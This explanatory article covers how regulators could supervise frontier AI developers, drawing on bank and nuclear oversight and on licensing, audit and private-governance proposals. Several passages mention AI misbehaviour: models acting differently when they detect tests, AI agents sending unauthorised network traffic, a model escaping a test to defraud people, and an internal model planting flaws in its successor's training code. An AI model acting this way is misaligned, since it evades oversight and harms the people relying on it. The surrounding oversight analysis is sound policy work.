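# How regulators can supervise frontier AI developers, and what supervision can reveal

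## What is regulatory supervision?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the most serious risks arise before a model reaches the public, and developers know far more about their models than any government does. Regulatory supervision is one way for a state to narrow that gap. Public officials continuously monitor a company, can obtain information it has not published, and have discretion over how to respond. Governments have long overseen banks and nuclear plants this way.

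Outsiders can learn a good deal about a released model from user complaints, independent research, press coverage and competitors' analysis. These sources aren't available for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators have no independent way to tell which internal systems exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for. These systems may also be riskier than released ones, because staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may let an internal model change experimental code or start training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable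 models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that models can also be stolen at this stage.

Ordinary legal powers do not easily close the gap. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company before demanding documents. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for a model used only internally, because whether the law applies depends on facts the regulator cannot yet demand, such as how much computing power went into training and what the model can do.

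*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Much of the interest in supervision comes from this dilemma, because supervision lets officials start learning before legislators settle on detailed rules.

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision by two elements, information-gathering powers and discretionary authority, and traces both to the oversight of banks. Information-gathering powers let officials read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at every level and ask for more data without first opening an investigation. Discretionary authority lets them choose how to respond to what they learn. They might offer informal advice, require a change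 in business practice, delay a product launch or move to formal enforcement.

Neither element is worth much alone, because an official who can read everything but has no powers can't act on what they learn, and one with wide powers but no inside knowledge has to guess when to use them or wait for an accident. But combining the two puts a lot of trust in individual civil servants, who may act arbitrarily or grow too deferential to the industry. Wills accepts this. In the longer article behind his post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

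Supervision can depend heavily on examiners' judgement, as an example from American banking shows. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework adds no new requirements, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners consider factors such as whether anyone can reverse an AI system's action and how much the system may do on its own. A simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could worry them more than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

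Supervision there covers banks that use AI, not the firms that build it, though that may change in Europe. Officials met in Paris on 2 December 2026 to discuss the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU law on how financial firms withstand technology failures. They indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct financial supervision because the financial industry depends on them, as Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported.

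### How supervision differs from other oversight

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. These are fixed rules, so an official only has to check whether the report arrived in time, not whether the deadline suited the case. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, contrasts specific rules with high-level principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure". Under supervision, an official decides what such a principle requires of a particular company at a particular time. Companies may reasonably prefer specific rules, since flexible oversight, as Wills concedes, can leave them unsure how to comply.

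But rules also contain terms that are open to interpretation. SB 53 requires large developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that the legislature did not define "extensively". Developers also set their own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. Without a supervisor to dispute its reading, a developer largely interprets its own obligations.

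Under licensing, a company needs approval before it can operate or release a system. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October 2026 but had not introduced as a bill by late November, would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress to operate. Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charters would come up for reapproval every ten years and that high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Licensing suits events with a clear date, but an internal model may pass gradually from experiment to daily reliance, with no moment that anybody would call deployment.

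Anderljung and colleagues distinguish supervision from licensing differently: a licence prevents harm in advance, while a supervisory authority penalises non-compliance after the fact. This distinction fits an agency that relies mainly on fines better than it fits Wills's supervisors, who can delay a launch based on what they have learned inside the company. Licensing and supervision are also easy to combine. The authority in Jayapal's framework, for example, would both grant charters and oversee compliance.

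An auditor usually starts with a predetermined question, such as whether a company follows its own procedures or a published standard, and leaves after writing a report. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a system of audits for AI in 2026. Accredited private verifiers would check whether developers comply with their safety frameworks, and the government would assign some of the audits. ARI would also let the government direct "for-cause" examinations, which are closer to supervision because a specific concern triggers them rather than a schedule.

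Model evaluators test the model, for example by measuring how much it can help with a cyberattack, whereas supervisors watch the company. A test score doesn't show whether managers read it, whether they changed the release date because of it, or whether the company was already running a more capable version internally. Evaluators also "can look and warn, but not stop", according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who holds authority over frontier AI.

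Criminal investigators start from a suspected offence and look for evidence that can prove it in court, whereas a supervisor needs no suspicion and may spend years overseeing a company that has broken no law. Jayapal's framework would give prosecutors a role in AI by requiring executives to sign quarterly safety and compliance certifications under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false certification could lead to a criminal case. That might deter some lies, but it would not address dangers that executives had honestly failed to notice.

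### The four instruments

Supervisors of AI developers would rely on four main instruments. Standing meetings are regular conversations between officials and a company's staff, from directors to engineers, in which officials can ask follow-up questions that a form would not include. A named supervisor is an official or team responsible for one company and accountable for understanding it. In an information request, a regulator asks a company for specific documents, data or answers, which the company may or may not be legally required to provide. Outcome data are records of what happened in use, such as incidents, near misses and safeguard failures, rather than descriptions of procedures.

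Used alone, these tools leave obvious gaps. Kwon and Casper observe that to use a power to request information, a regulator must already know what to ask for and whom to ask. It may learn this from a passing remark in a meeting. They also observe that incident reports cover failures but not the ordinary operations that came before, so the regulator has no baseline for noticing something odd. A team that has followed one company for a few years has at least some idea of what is normal there.

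### Rare, delayed and concealed risks

Problems are easiest for a regulator to detect when they are frequent, quick to appear and visible. If a chatbot misquotes prices to thousands of customers, some will complain within hours, and the regulator has little need to sit in on company meetings to find out. The risks that lead people to propose supervision for AI tend to be rare, slow to appear or hard to see.

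A rare risk is one that seldom or never produces an event, so a record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. The standard example is AI help with developing biological weapons, where there have been too few attacks to calculate a rate. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

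A delayed risk produces its harm long after its cause. Suppose a developer lets an internal model write part of the code that trains its successor, and the model introduces a flaw. The flaw may do no damage until the successor is in wide use. By then, the people who reviewed the code may have moved to other work, and the company may have used the same code to train more models.

Risks count as concealed when a person or an AI system hides the evidence, or when a model behaves differently under observation. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish test settings from real-world use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release. A company can also conceal a risk, for example by describing a failed safeguard as a minor fault. The categories overlap, and a flaw in a training process could easily be rare, delayed and concealed at once.

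### A five-step test

To judge what supervision can do about risks like these, it helps to follow a single problem from its origin to an official's decision. The test below is this reference's own device and comes from no statute or study. A supervisor acts on a risk only if all of the following happen:

1. The problem leaves a record.
2. Someone in the company notices it.
3. The news reaches the supervisor.
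4. The supervisor recognises its meaning.
5. The supervisor acts.

Suppose that each step succeeds 80% of the time and that the steps are independent of one another. The chance that a problem gets through all of them is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so supervisors act on about 33% of problems and miss the other two-thirds. Nobody has measured the 80%. It is an illustrative figure for a system in which everyone does fairly well, and the result is still poor. Perfecting one step while the others stay at 80% raises the total only to 41%. For supervisors to act on 80% of problems, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time. A single bad step also does disproportionate damage: with four steps at 80% and one at 10%, the total falls to about 4%.

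The assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful. A company that keeps good logs probably also employs people who read them and managers who pass on bad news, so the steps are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the same fifth of problems would fail at every step and supervisors would act on the other 80%, a much higher share than if the steps were independent. But concealing a problem may well keep it out of usable records, hide it from honest staff and keep it out of reports to the regulator. Supervisors could then act on a respectable share of all problems but almost none of the concealed ones.

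A record can also exist for some time before anyone understands it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A supervisor who relied on the company to volunteer important news would have heard nothing between May and July, even if everyone at the company was honest. Whistleblower protection solves only part of this problem. Kwon and Casper point out that an insider has to recognise the issue, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their career.

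Information that reaches a regulator may not be detailed enough to interpret. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. Kwon and Casper stress that the underlying evaluation data stay with the company, so an official may have no way to check the summaries. Meetings, requests for information and a supervisor who knows the company can all make the information easier to interpret. They help less with acting on it, which requires legal authority and an official willing to use it against a company that will often know the technology better.

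## How do bank and nuclear supervisors do their work?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a standing team to each of the largest banks it oversees. Outsiders rarely see these teams at work because most of their communication with the banks is confidential. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) is one detailed public account, written by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the central bank's regional arm that covers Wall Street. It draws on discussions with supervisors and internal records of staff hours and findings. It describes how the system works from the inside but does not judge how well it works.

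### A year at one bank

A senior supervisory officer leads the team and deals directly with the bank's chief executive and board. A deputy runs the team from day to day. Financial analysts follow the bank's earnings, cash and capital (the bank's own funds, which absorb losses) and talk mainly to the chief financial officer. Other members each follow a line of business or a function such as pay and governance. Risk specialists, assigned long-term from separate departments, cover dangers such as bad loans or a sudden shortage of cash.

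In a revised edition of the paper, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) report that teams for the largest firms in 2014 averaged 12 people and ranged from 8 to 21, plus about 9 risk specialists. So at the biggest banks, some 20 or 30 officials watched a company with more than 200,000 employees. The top group then had 16 firms, including insurers and foreign banks, and the New York Fed oversaw 12 of them. The group has since shrunk to the eight American banks that matter most to the world's financial system. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30% by the end of 2026.

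The team starts the year with a list of the bank's main risks, which the senior officer turns into a supervision plan. A committee that coordinates oversight of all the largest firms sets the final priorities and reviews the plan twice a year. The bank never sees the plan. Teams try to leave some hours free for unexpected problems, although they are usually short of staff.

Much of the work is reading. The bank sends daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its businesses, risks and internal controls, and the team can ask for any other report or data the bank produces. This is more than anyone could study closely, so supervisors mostly look for changes since the last report. They are especially interested in papers written for directors and senior managers, because these show what the people in charge knew when they made a decision.

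When something looks wrong or unfamiliar, the team can start a separate project. The quicker kind, called enhanced continuous monitoring, might involve extra meetings, a special data request and a check on a few transactions. The other kind, a targeted examination, is more formal. The team writes to the bank to announce it and ask for documents, sets out the questions in a memo, carries out its tests, presents the results to managers and sends a written report. More senior officials review each stage. Eisenbach and colleagues found that teams often preferred enhanced continuous monitoring because an examination can take a long time to start and finish. But an examination officially reserves people's time, which a busy team may need.

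Once a year the team combines its findings into a rating. In 2015 this ran from 1 (best) to 5 and covered risk management, financial condition and the danger that other parts of the group posed to its banks. The team proposed the rating, and the coordinating committee usually considered all the largest firms together so that no team was much harsher than another. A poor rating could stop a bank from merging or opening branches. The Federal Reserve has since given the largest banks separate ratings for capital, liquidity (whether they can pay what they owe on time), and governance and controls.

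### Why supervisors start with risk management

Supervisors normally look at how a bank finds, measures and limits its own risks before they check some of the underlying loans or trades. Twenty officials can't recheck millions of loans, but they can find out whether the bank has competent people checking them and whether anybody listens to those people. A weakness in the bank's process can also affect loans it hasn't made yet.

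The Federal Reserve expects a bank to manage its own risks. If supervisors approved individual trades, they would share the blame when those trades lost money. They still need to examine some trades to check that the bank follows its written policies. For capital and liquidity, they go further and assess for themselves whether the bank has enough.

Supervision that focuses on a bank's risk management and controls can fail when the bank has excellent procedures but everyone applying them shares the same mistaken assumption. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed decided that its teams had focused too narrowly on risk management and controls. In 2011 it reorganised the teams to pay more attention to how each bank made its money, since an unusually profitable business may be profitable because it is dangerous.

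### What a meeting adds to a form

Some of a team's standing meetings have an agenda, and others give managers a chance to talk about what is new. Eisenbach and colleagues give the example of a supervisor asking, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

Suppose a bank has doubled its lending to property developers. A form can show that the risk committee approved the change and when. A supervisor who questions the bank might learn that the committee received the papers the evening before the decision, or that the loss estimates came entirely from years when property prices were rising. The supervisor can then ask who objected.

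Teams often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can signal trouble. For example, a chief executive may describe a long debate that the head of risk doesn't remember.

Still, managers learn what supervisors like to hear, and their conversations may go unrecorded. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) did not have to record key discussions with bankers, even though these could affect whether the agency took action (GAO 2019). Without a record, the next team of supervisors learns little from those discussions, and that team may arrive soon. The Federal Reserve requires senior officers to move to another firm at least every five years. In records that start in 2000, their average stay at the largest firms supervised from New York was about 2.3 years. Rotation makes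 it harder for officials to adopt the bank's point of view, but it also gives them little time to get to know such a large company.

### Horizontal reviews and stress tests

A team that knows one bank well may not realise that its practices are worse than other banks', or that all the large banks have taken the same risk. Horizontal reviews, which examine one question across several firms, are meant to catch these problems. Specialists from different teams also met about once a week in New York to compare notes. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that about half of the teams' work covered more than one firm. Only about a sixth of recorded hours were logged under formal horizontal programmes, so much of this comparison probably took place during ordinary monitoring.

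The best-known horizontal exercise is the stress test. The Federal Reserve describes an imaginary crisis, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and estimates how much each bank would lose. It then compares the capital left over with the legal minimum. For example, a bank's capital might fall by 4 percentage points in the crisis, from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8%, which is still above the basic minimum of 4.5%.

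The wider review built around this test covered 31 firms in 2015. The Federal Reserve could object to a bank's capital plan and restrict its dividends and share buybacks. Since 2020 it has instead used the test to set an extra capital buffer for each bank. The bank in this example would need a buffer of at least 4 percentage points on top of the 4.5%, plus an allowance for planned dividends. Similar annual reviews in 2015 covered the banks' cash reserves and their plans for failing in an orderly way.

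A stress test gives supervisors some evidence about a crisis that hasn't happened, which loss records can't provide. But the value of that evidence depends on the crisis imagined, and a bank can pass a test built around a recession and then fail for a different reason.

### From an informal remark to the loss of a licence

Supervisors can respond to a problem in many ways, and they don't have to start with the mildest.

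| Response | What it means for the bank | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in a meeting | Managers hear a concern and may choose to act on it | No |
| Supervisory observation | The bank learns of a shortcoming but has no duty to fix it | No |
| Matter requiring attention | The bank must fix a problem within a reasonable time | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The bank must start fixing a more serious or repeated problem at once | No |
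| Memorandum of understanding | The bank agrees to fix several problems and often accepts restrictions meanwhile | No |
| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | The bank has a legally enforceable duty to change | Usually |
| Fine, limit on growth or forced sale of assets | The bank pays a penalty or loses some freedom to do business | Usually |
| Loss of charter or deposit insurance | The bank can no longer operate as an insured bank | Yes |

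The last step involves other authorities. The OCC or a state grants a bank's charter, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can end its deposit insurance. Short of that, limits on growth can still be severe. After a scandal over accounts customers never asked for, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and did not lift the cap until June 2025.

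Almost all written actions by bank supervisors are mild. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the two mildest forms made up roughly 97% of the New York Fed's written actions toward the largest firms. It issued about 1,340 matters requiring attention and 160 matters requiring immediate attention, compared with about 20 confidential agreements and about 20 formal public actions.

This might mean that a quiet written demand usually works, or that supervisors were reluctant to go further; the counts don't show which. GAO's *Bank Supervision* later found gaps in the procedures for escalating concerns that banks had not dealt with. Fixing problems was also slow. The matters requiring attention that had been resolved took 1.4 years on average, but about half of all those issued were still open, so the true average must have been longer.

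### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has changed much of this practice since 2015. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) set out a new approach for examiners in October 2025. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in the announcement the following month that the aim was to sharpen the focus of supervision rather than narrow it (Federal Reserve, 2025). The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) noted that the OCC and the FDIC had proposed similar changes in October.

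A longer version replaced these principles in April 2026. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told staff not to give excessive attention to procedures and paperwork that pose no material risk to a bank's soundness. To issue a matter requiring attention on safety grounds, examiners must now find either significant actual harm to the bank's finances or "a significant probability of significant harm". An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires either an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm or abnormal harm that has already happened. Examiners can raise smaller problems as observations, which an earlier policy had eliminated and the memo restored.

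Horizontal reviews of the largest banks now need approval from the deputy director of supervision, who must decide that the benefits outweigh the costs. Examiners must judge banks against the Federal Reserve's expectations, not the best practice among competing banks. Stress tests continue because federal law requires them.

Supervisors have also changed how they follow up on findings. In 2015, they wanted to know whether a bank's improvements would last before they closed a finding. Under the new principles, they normally close it once the bank's internal auditors say the problem is fixed, unless they have found those auditors ineffective. They do not wait to see whether the improvement lasts, but they can issue a new finding if it doesn't.

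There is a reasonable case for these changes. A bank with dozens of open findings may put more effort into documenting its response than into dealing with its riskiest loans. Guynn and Williams also require examiners to describe problems plainly enough for a typical employee to understand. Banks have a reason to look for their own problems, because a bank that finds one and promptly starts fixing it will usually receive only an observation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) concluded that, on balance, the changes favour the banks.

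But weak procedures often appear long before any loss, and it is hard to show a significant probability of something that has never happened. The memo eases this problem by requiring only enough evidence to make an estimate plausible, letting the vice chair grant exceptions, and letting examiners send a serious issue up the management chain if their existing tools don't cover it. How much the memo restricts supervisors will depend on how often they use these options.

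### Inspectors at nuclear power stations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They walk through the plant, read control-room logs, watch maintenance and sit in on the operator's planning meetings. Federal rules require the company to give them free office space and immediate access, and forbid employees to warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. Inspectors take concerns to the plant's managers and to their own superiors, but do not run the reactor or tell its operators what to do. The NRC moves them to another site after seven years at most.

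Every nuclear plant receives baseline inspections, however good its record. Resident inspectors carry out many of these, and specialists from regional offices cover subjects such as radiation protection and security. Inspectors choose what to examine partly by how much it matters for preventing a serious accident. They also check whether the company finds and corrects its own faults, much as bank supervisors test risk management.

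The company reports a set of performance indicators every quarter. One counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is somewhat less than a year of continuous running. A result of up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. Indicators like this can't reveal a broken backup pump that nobody has needed yet, so the NRC relies on inspectors to find such faults.

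Inspection findings get the same four colours. For many findings about equipment, the NRC estimates how much the fault increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

- Green: less than 1 in 1,000,000
- White: from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000
- Yellow: from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000
- Red: more than 1 in 10,000

Imagine that a backup pump doesn't work for five weeks, or about a tenth of a year. If a whole year without the pump would add 5 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage, the five weeks add

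0.1 × 0.00005 = 0.000005

or 5 in 1,000,000, which makes the finding white. The company can challenge the assumptions behind the estimate, and arguments over a single colour can last for months.

The colours then determine how closely the NRC watches the plant. A plant with only green results gets the baseline inspections. One or two white results lead to an extra inspection of what went wrong and why. A yellow result, or three white ones in the same area of safety, leads to a broader inspection. After a red result, the NRC can send a large team to examine the whole plant, including whether staff feel free to report problems. If the NRC judges performance unacceptable, the plant is not allowed to operate, and the agency can suspend or revoke its licence.

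Bank supervisors have much more freedom than the NRC to decide how to respond to a finding. The NRC's system gives companies a better idea of what to expect, and the NRC publishes most results, so outsiders can see when a plant is getting worse. The system works less well for problems that are difficult to express as a probability, such as managers who discourage staff from reporting bad news. The details may change, because an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise this process and reduce unnecessary burdens.

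### Living on site or visiting

The OCC, like the NRC, has long placed examiners inside the companies it supervises. American Banker reported that a team of international regulators, reviewing the OCC at its head's request, urged it to move resident examiners out of the biggest banks. In 2017 Keith Noreika, then the agency's acting head, paused the move. He told Financial Advisor that he wanted effective supervision to continue, and he rejected the argument that working on site makes examiners too sympathetic to a bank. He supported moving examiners out of banks in places like Pittsburgh but opposed it in New York, where renting offices for them would cost far more.

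At the New York Fed, by contrast, the teams supervising the largest firms cut their time on site from about 90% of their hours during the previous decade to about 55% in 2014. By then, supervisors could access the banks' computer systems remotely, and the New York Fed wanted its staff to talk to one another more and keep some distance from the banks.

British bank regulators mostly work from their own offices. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reads banks' reports, meets with them regularly and visits them for particular reviews. It can also require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert.

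The British and American systems differ in many other ways, so it is hard to say which arrangement works better. The case for basing inspectors on site is strongest at a nuclear plant, where they might notice a leak or an exhausted crew that no computer system records. Even there, they can miss serious damage. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio failed to discover corrosion that had eaten deep into the reactor's lid by 2002. Most of a bank's activity is already recorded as data, so a remote supervisor mainly misses chance conversations and a sense of the mood in the building.

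### What makes these systems workable

Both systems depend on having few companies to watch. The United States has eight banks in the top group and fewer than 60 nuclear power stations. The New York Fed had about 675 supervision staff at the end of 2014, too few to assign 20 to each of several thousand small banks. Smaller banks get periodic examinations instead.

The possible losses also have to be large enough to justify the expense. If each official cost $400,000 a year, a team of 20 would cost $8 million a year. That would be too much to spend on supervising a restaurant chain, but reasonable for a large bank. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 was initially estimated to cost the federal deposit insurance fund $20 billion.

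Companies usually pay for their own supervision. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from fees, and the OCC and the Prudential Regulation Authority also charge the firms they oversee. The Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own income, although it collects charges from large banks and passes them to the Treasury. Fees make it easier for a regulator to grow with its industry, but an agency that depends on them may worry about losing the companies that pay.

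Finally, supervisors and companies need some agreement on how to measure danger. Bank supervisors use capital ratios, and nuclear supervisors use the estimated chance of core damage. With these measures, an official can tell a company how much too high its risk is, and the company can reply with its own calculation. The measures can mislead, and banks with healthy-looking ratios have failed. Governments and AI developers have no accepted measure of this kind for the chance that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe.

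## Why supervise AI developers, and what would a programme contain?

The lack of an agreed measure of danger is a reason both for and against supervising AI developers. Without one, legislators can't write a limit on risk into law, so they may prefer to leave the judgement to officials who follow each company closely, but those officials won't have a measure either.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision is still the best choice because frontier AI meets his three conditions for supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. His argument fails if any one of these is false. The goal is to get the benefits of innovation while avoiding the risks, which he calls the "Goldilocks ambition" of AI policy.

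### Could another kind of regulation do the job?

Fixed rules are predictable and cheap to enforce, but they go out of date quickly in this industry. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a rough proxy for capability. The same year, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) concludes that the bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

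*From Principles to Rules* recommends starting mainly with broad principles and moving towards specific rules over time. The advice rests on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to invent better practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. According to the paper, relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

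The case for supervision depends most on the claim that judging a company's practices takes less knowledge than writing rules for them. For example, an official needs to know less to notice that a company has never tested its emergency shutdown than to write a shutdown procedure that suits every company. The claim is weaker for hard technical questions, because an official who doesn't know what evidence would show that a model is safe may not be able to tell whether the company's evidence is good enough.

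Somebody has to interpret broad principles, so they aren't really an alternative to supervision. Lawsuits are a more independent alternative. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people. But he thinks that suing a developer over its customers' misuse is like suing a phone company over fraud committed by phone. He also notes that judges and juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and that only about half of the money reaches the victims. For the worst risks, the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because it couldn't pay the full damages.

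Ball would prefer private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, which would certify the developer and audit it once a year. In return, victims could not sue the developer for harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If an overseer was negligent, the commission could withdraw its licence, and every developer under that overseer would then lose this protection.

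Private overseers have some advantages over a government agency. They can probably pay higher salaries and try new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor compliance. Developers would also have a reason to avoid a lenient overseer, since they could lose their protection because of another company's mistake. But if four developers used the same overseer and one caused a disaster, withdrawing the overseer's licence would punish three companies that did nothing wrong, so the commission might hesitate to do it.

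Internal deployment is a bigger gap in Ball's scheme. The legal protection it offers covers misuse by customers, so joining doesn't protect a company in its own use of its models. Ball wants oversight to reach internal models, but the scheme is voluntary, so a developer worried about what an overseer might find could stay out.

Ball took much of the idea from a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses such markets alongside official registers of frontier models and AI agents. A register would help any kind of overseer because it could show which models exist.

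ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that government officials carry out every examination at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. If such a market emerges, the government and a verifier of the developer's choice would both examine each area of risk. Later, two verifiers would do most of this work, and the government would choose one of them. Fees would pass through a government fund, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Unlike Ball, ARI would not give developers protection from lawsuits for passing an examination.

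Even in the last phase, officials would do some examinations themselves to keep the skill to check the verifiers' work. Verifiers could judge whether a developer follows its published safety framework. But a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly, and only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough. ARI also wants both model tests and a standing team of examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's. Tests might show that a model had passed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing about it, while examiners might discover that the company never ran the tests.

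In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should spend heavily now on expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers, but avoid detailed requirements until the need is clear. They distrust early rules because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also oppose waiting to build these capacities, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years.

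This is close to what Wills proposes for the early years, when supervisors would mostly learn about the companies and pass good safety practices from one company to another. But Winter and Bullock want policies that place only negligible burdens on developers, and having a team of officials question engineers every week would probably be more than a negligible burden.

The claim that no other approach can work is therefore too strong for some risks. Lawsuits and private audits might be enough to deal with fraud by a chatbot's customers. The claim is much more convincing for training and internal deployment, which outsiders can't see. The serious proposals for addressing this problem give someone continuing access to the company and some freedom to judge what they find. They differ mainly on whether that person should be a public official.

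### Supervising companies rather than models

Wills would forbid companies to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision. ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to look at the company's total spending. In their example, the law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

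One of their reasons is that computing power is difficult to count. It is unclear, for example, whether repeated work should count twice when a company restarts a failed training run from an earlier point, or whether the total should include the computing used to produce artificial training data. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever answers kept them under the limit.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models, a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but the two together could be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky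 overnight, which rarely happens to a drug that has already left the factory.

A law that covered only developers whose models show dangerous abilities would be worse, because a company could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

A developer might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Banking law already has tests for whether companies are under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be obvious in an industry with perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier. They take more seriously the objection that small companies may eventually be able to build models that help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. Supervision doesn't solve this problem either, since no government could afford a dedicated team for each of several hundred companies.

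### Is the goal worth the discretion?

A simple calculation shows why people disagree about this. Suppose that delaying a model for a month costs the developer and its customers $500 million, and that a disaster would cost $500 billion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than

$500 million ÷ $500 billion = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Both costs are invented, and nobody can say whether a particular delay would lower the chance by 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. An official who imagines a large enough disaster could justify almost any order. Winter and Bullock add that powerful AI might itself prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, so delay can increase risk too.

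Giving officials this much freedom without legal limits would be unwise. Under ARI's proposal, only senior officials in named posts could issue an emergency order to stop training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. This is a good safeguard against arbitrary orders, but a danger that builds slowly might never meet the standard.

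Refusing to create a supervisor doesn't necessarily prevent arbitrary decisions. ARI claims that in 2026 the Trump administration was already regularly preventing the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. If so, companies were subject to the government's discretion without the limits that a law on supervision could set.

A related complaint is that a developer may spend months on a model without knowing whether its supervisor will accept the safeguards. Large companies can afford lawyers and regular meetings to find out, and a high spending threshold would exempt small ones. But delay can still be expensive, and Ball argues that every month matters in the competition with China.

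ARI says that if a supervisor and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop further development or deployment until someone resolves the dispute. That is sensible when the danger is severe. But if the rule applied in every case, a nervous official could hold up a project simply by asking more questions, so supervisors also need deadlines.

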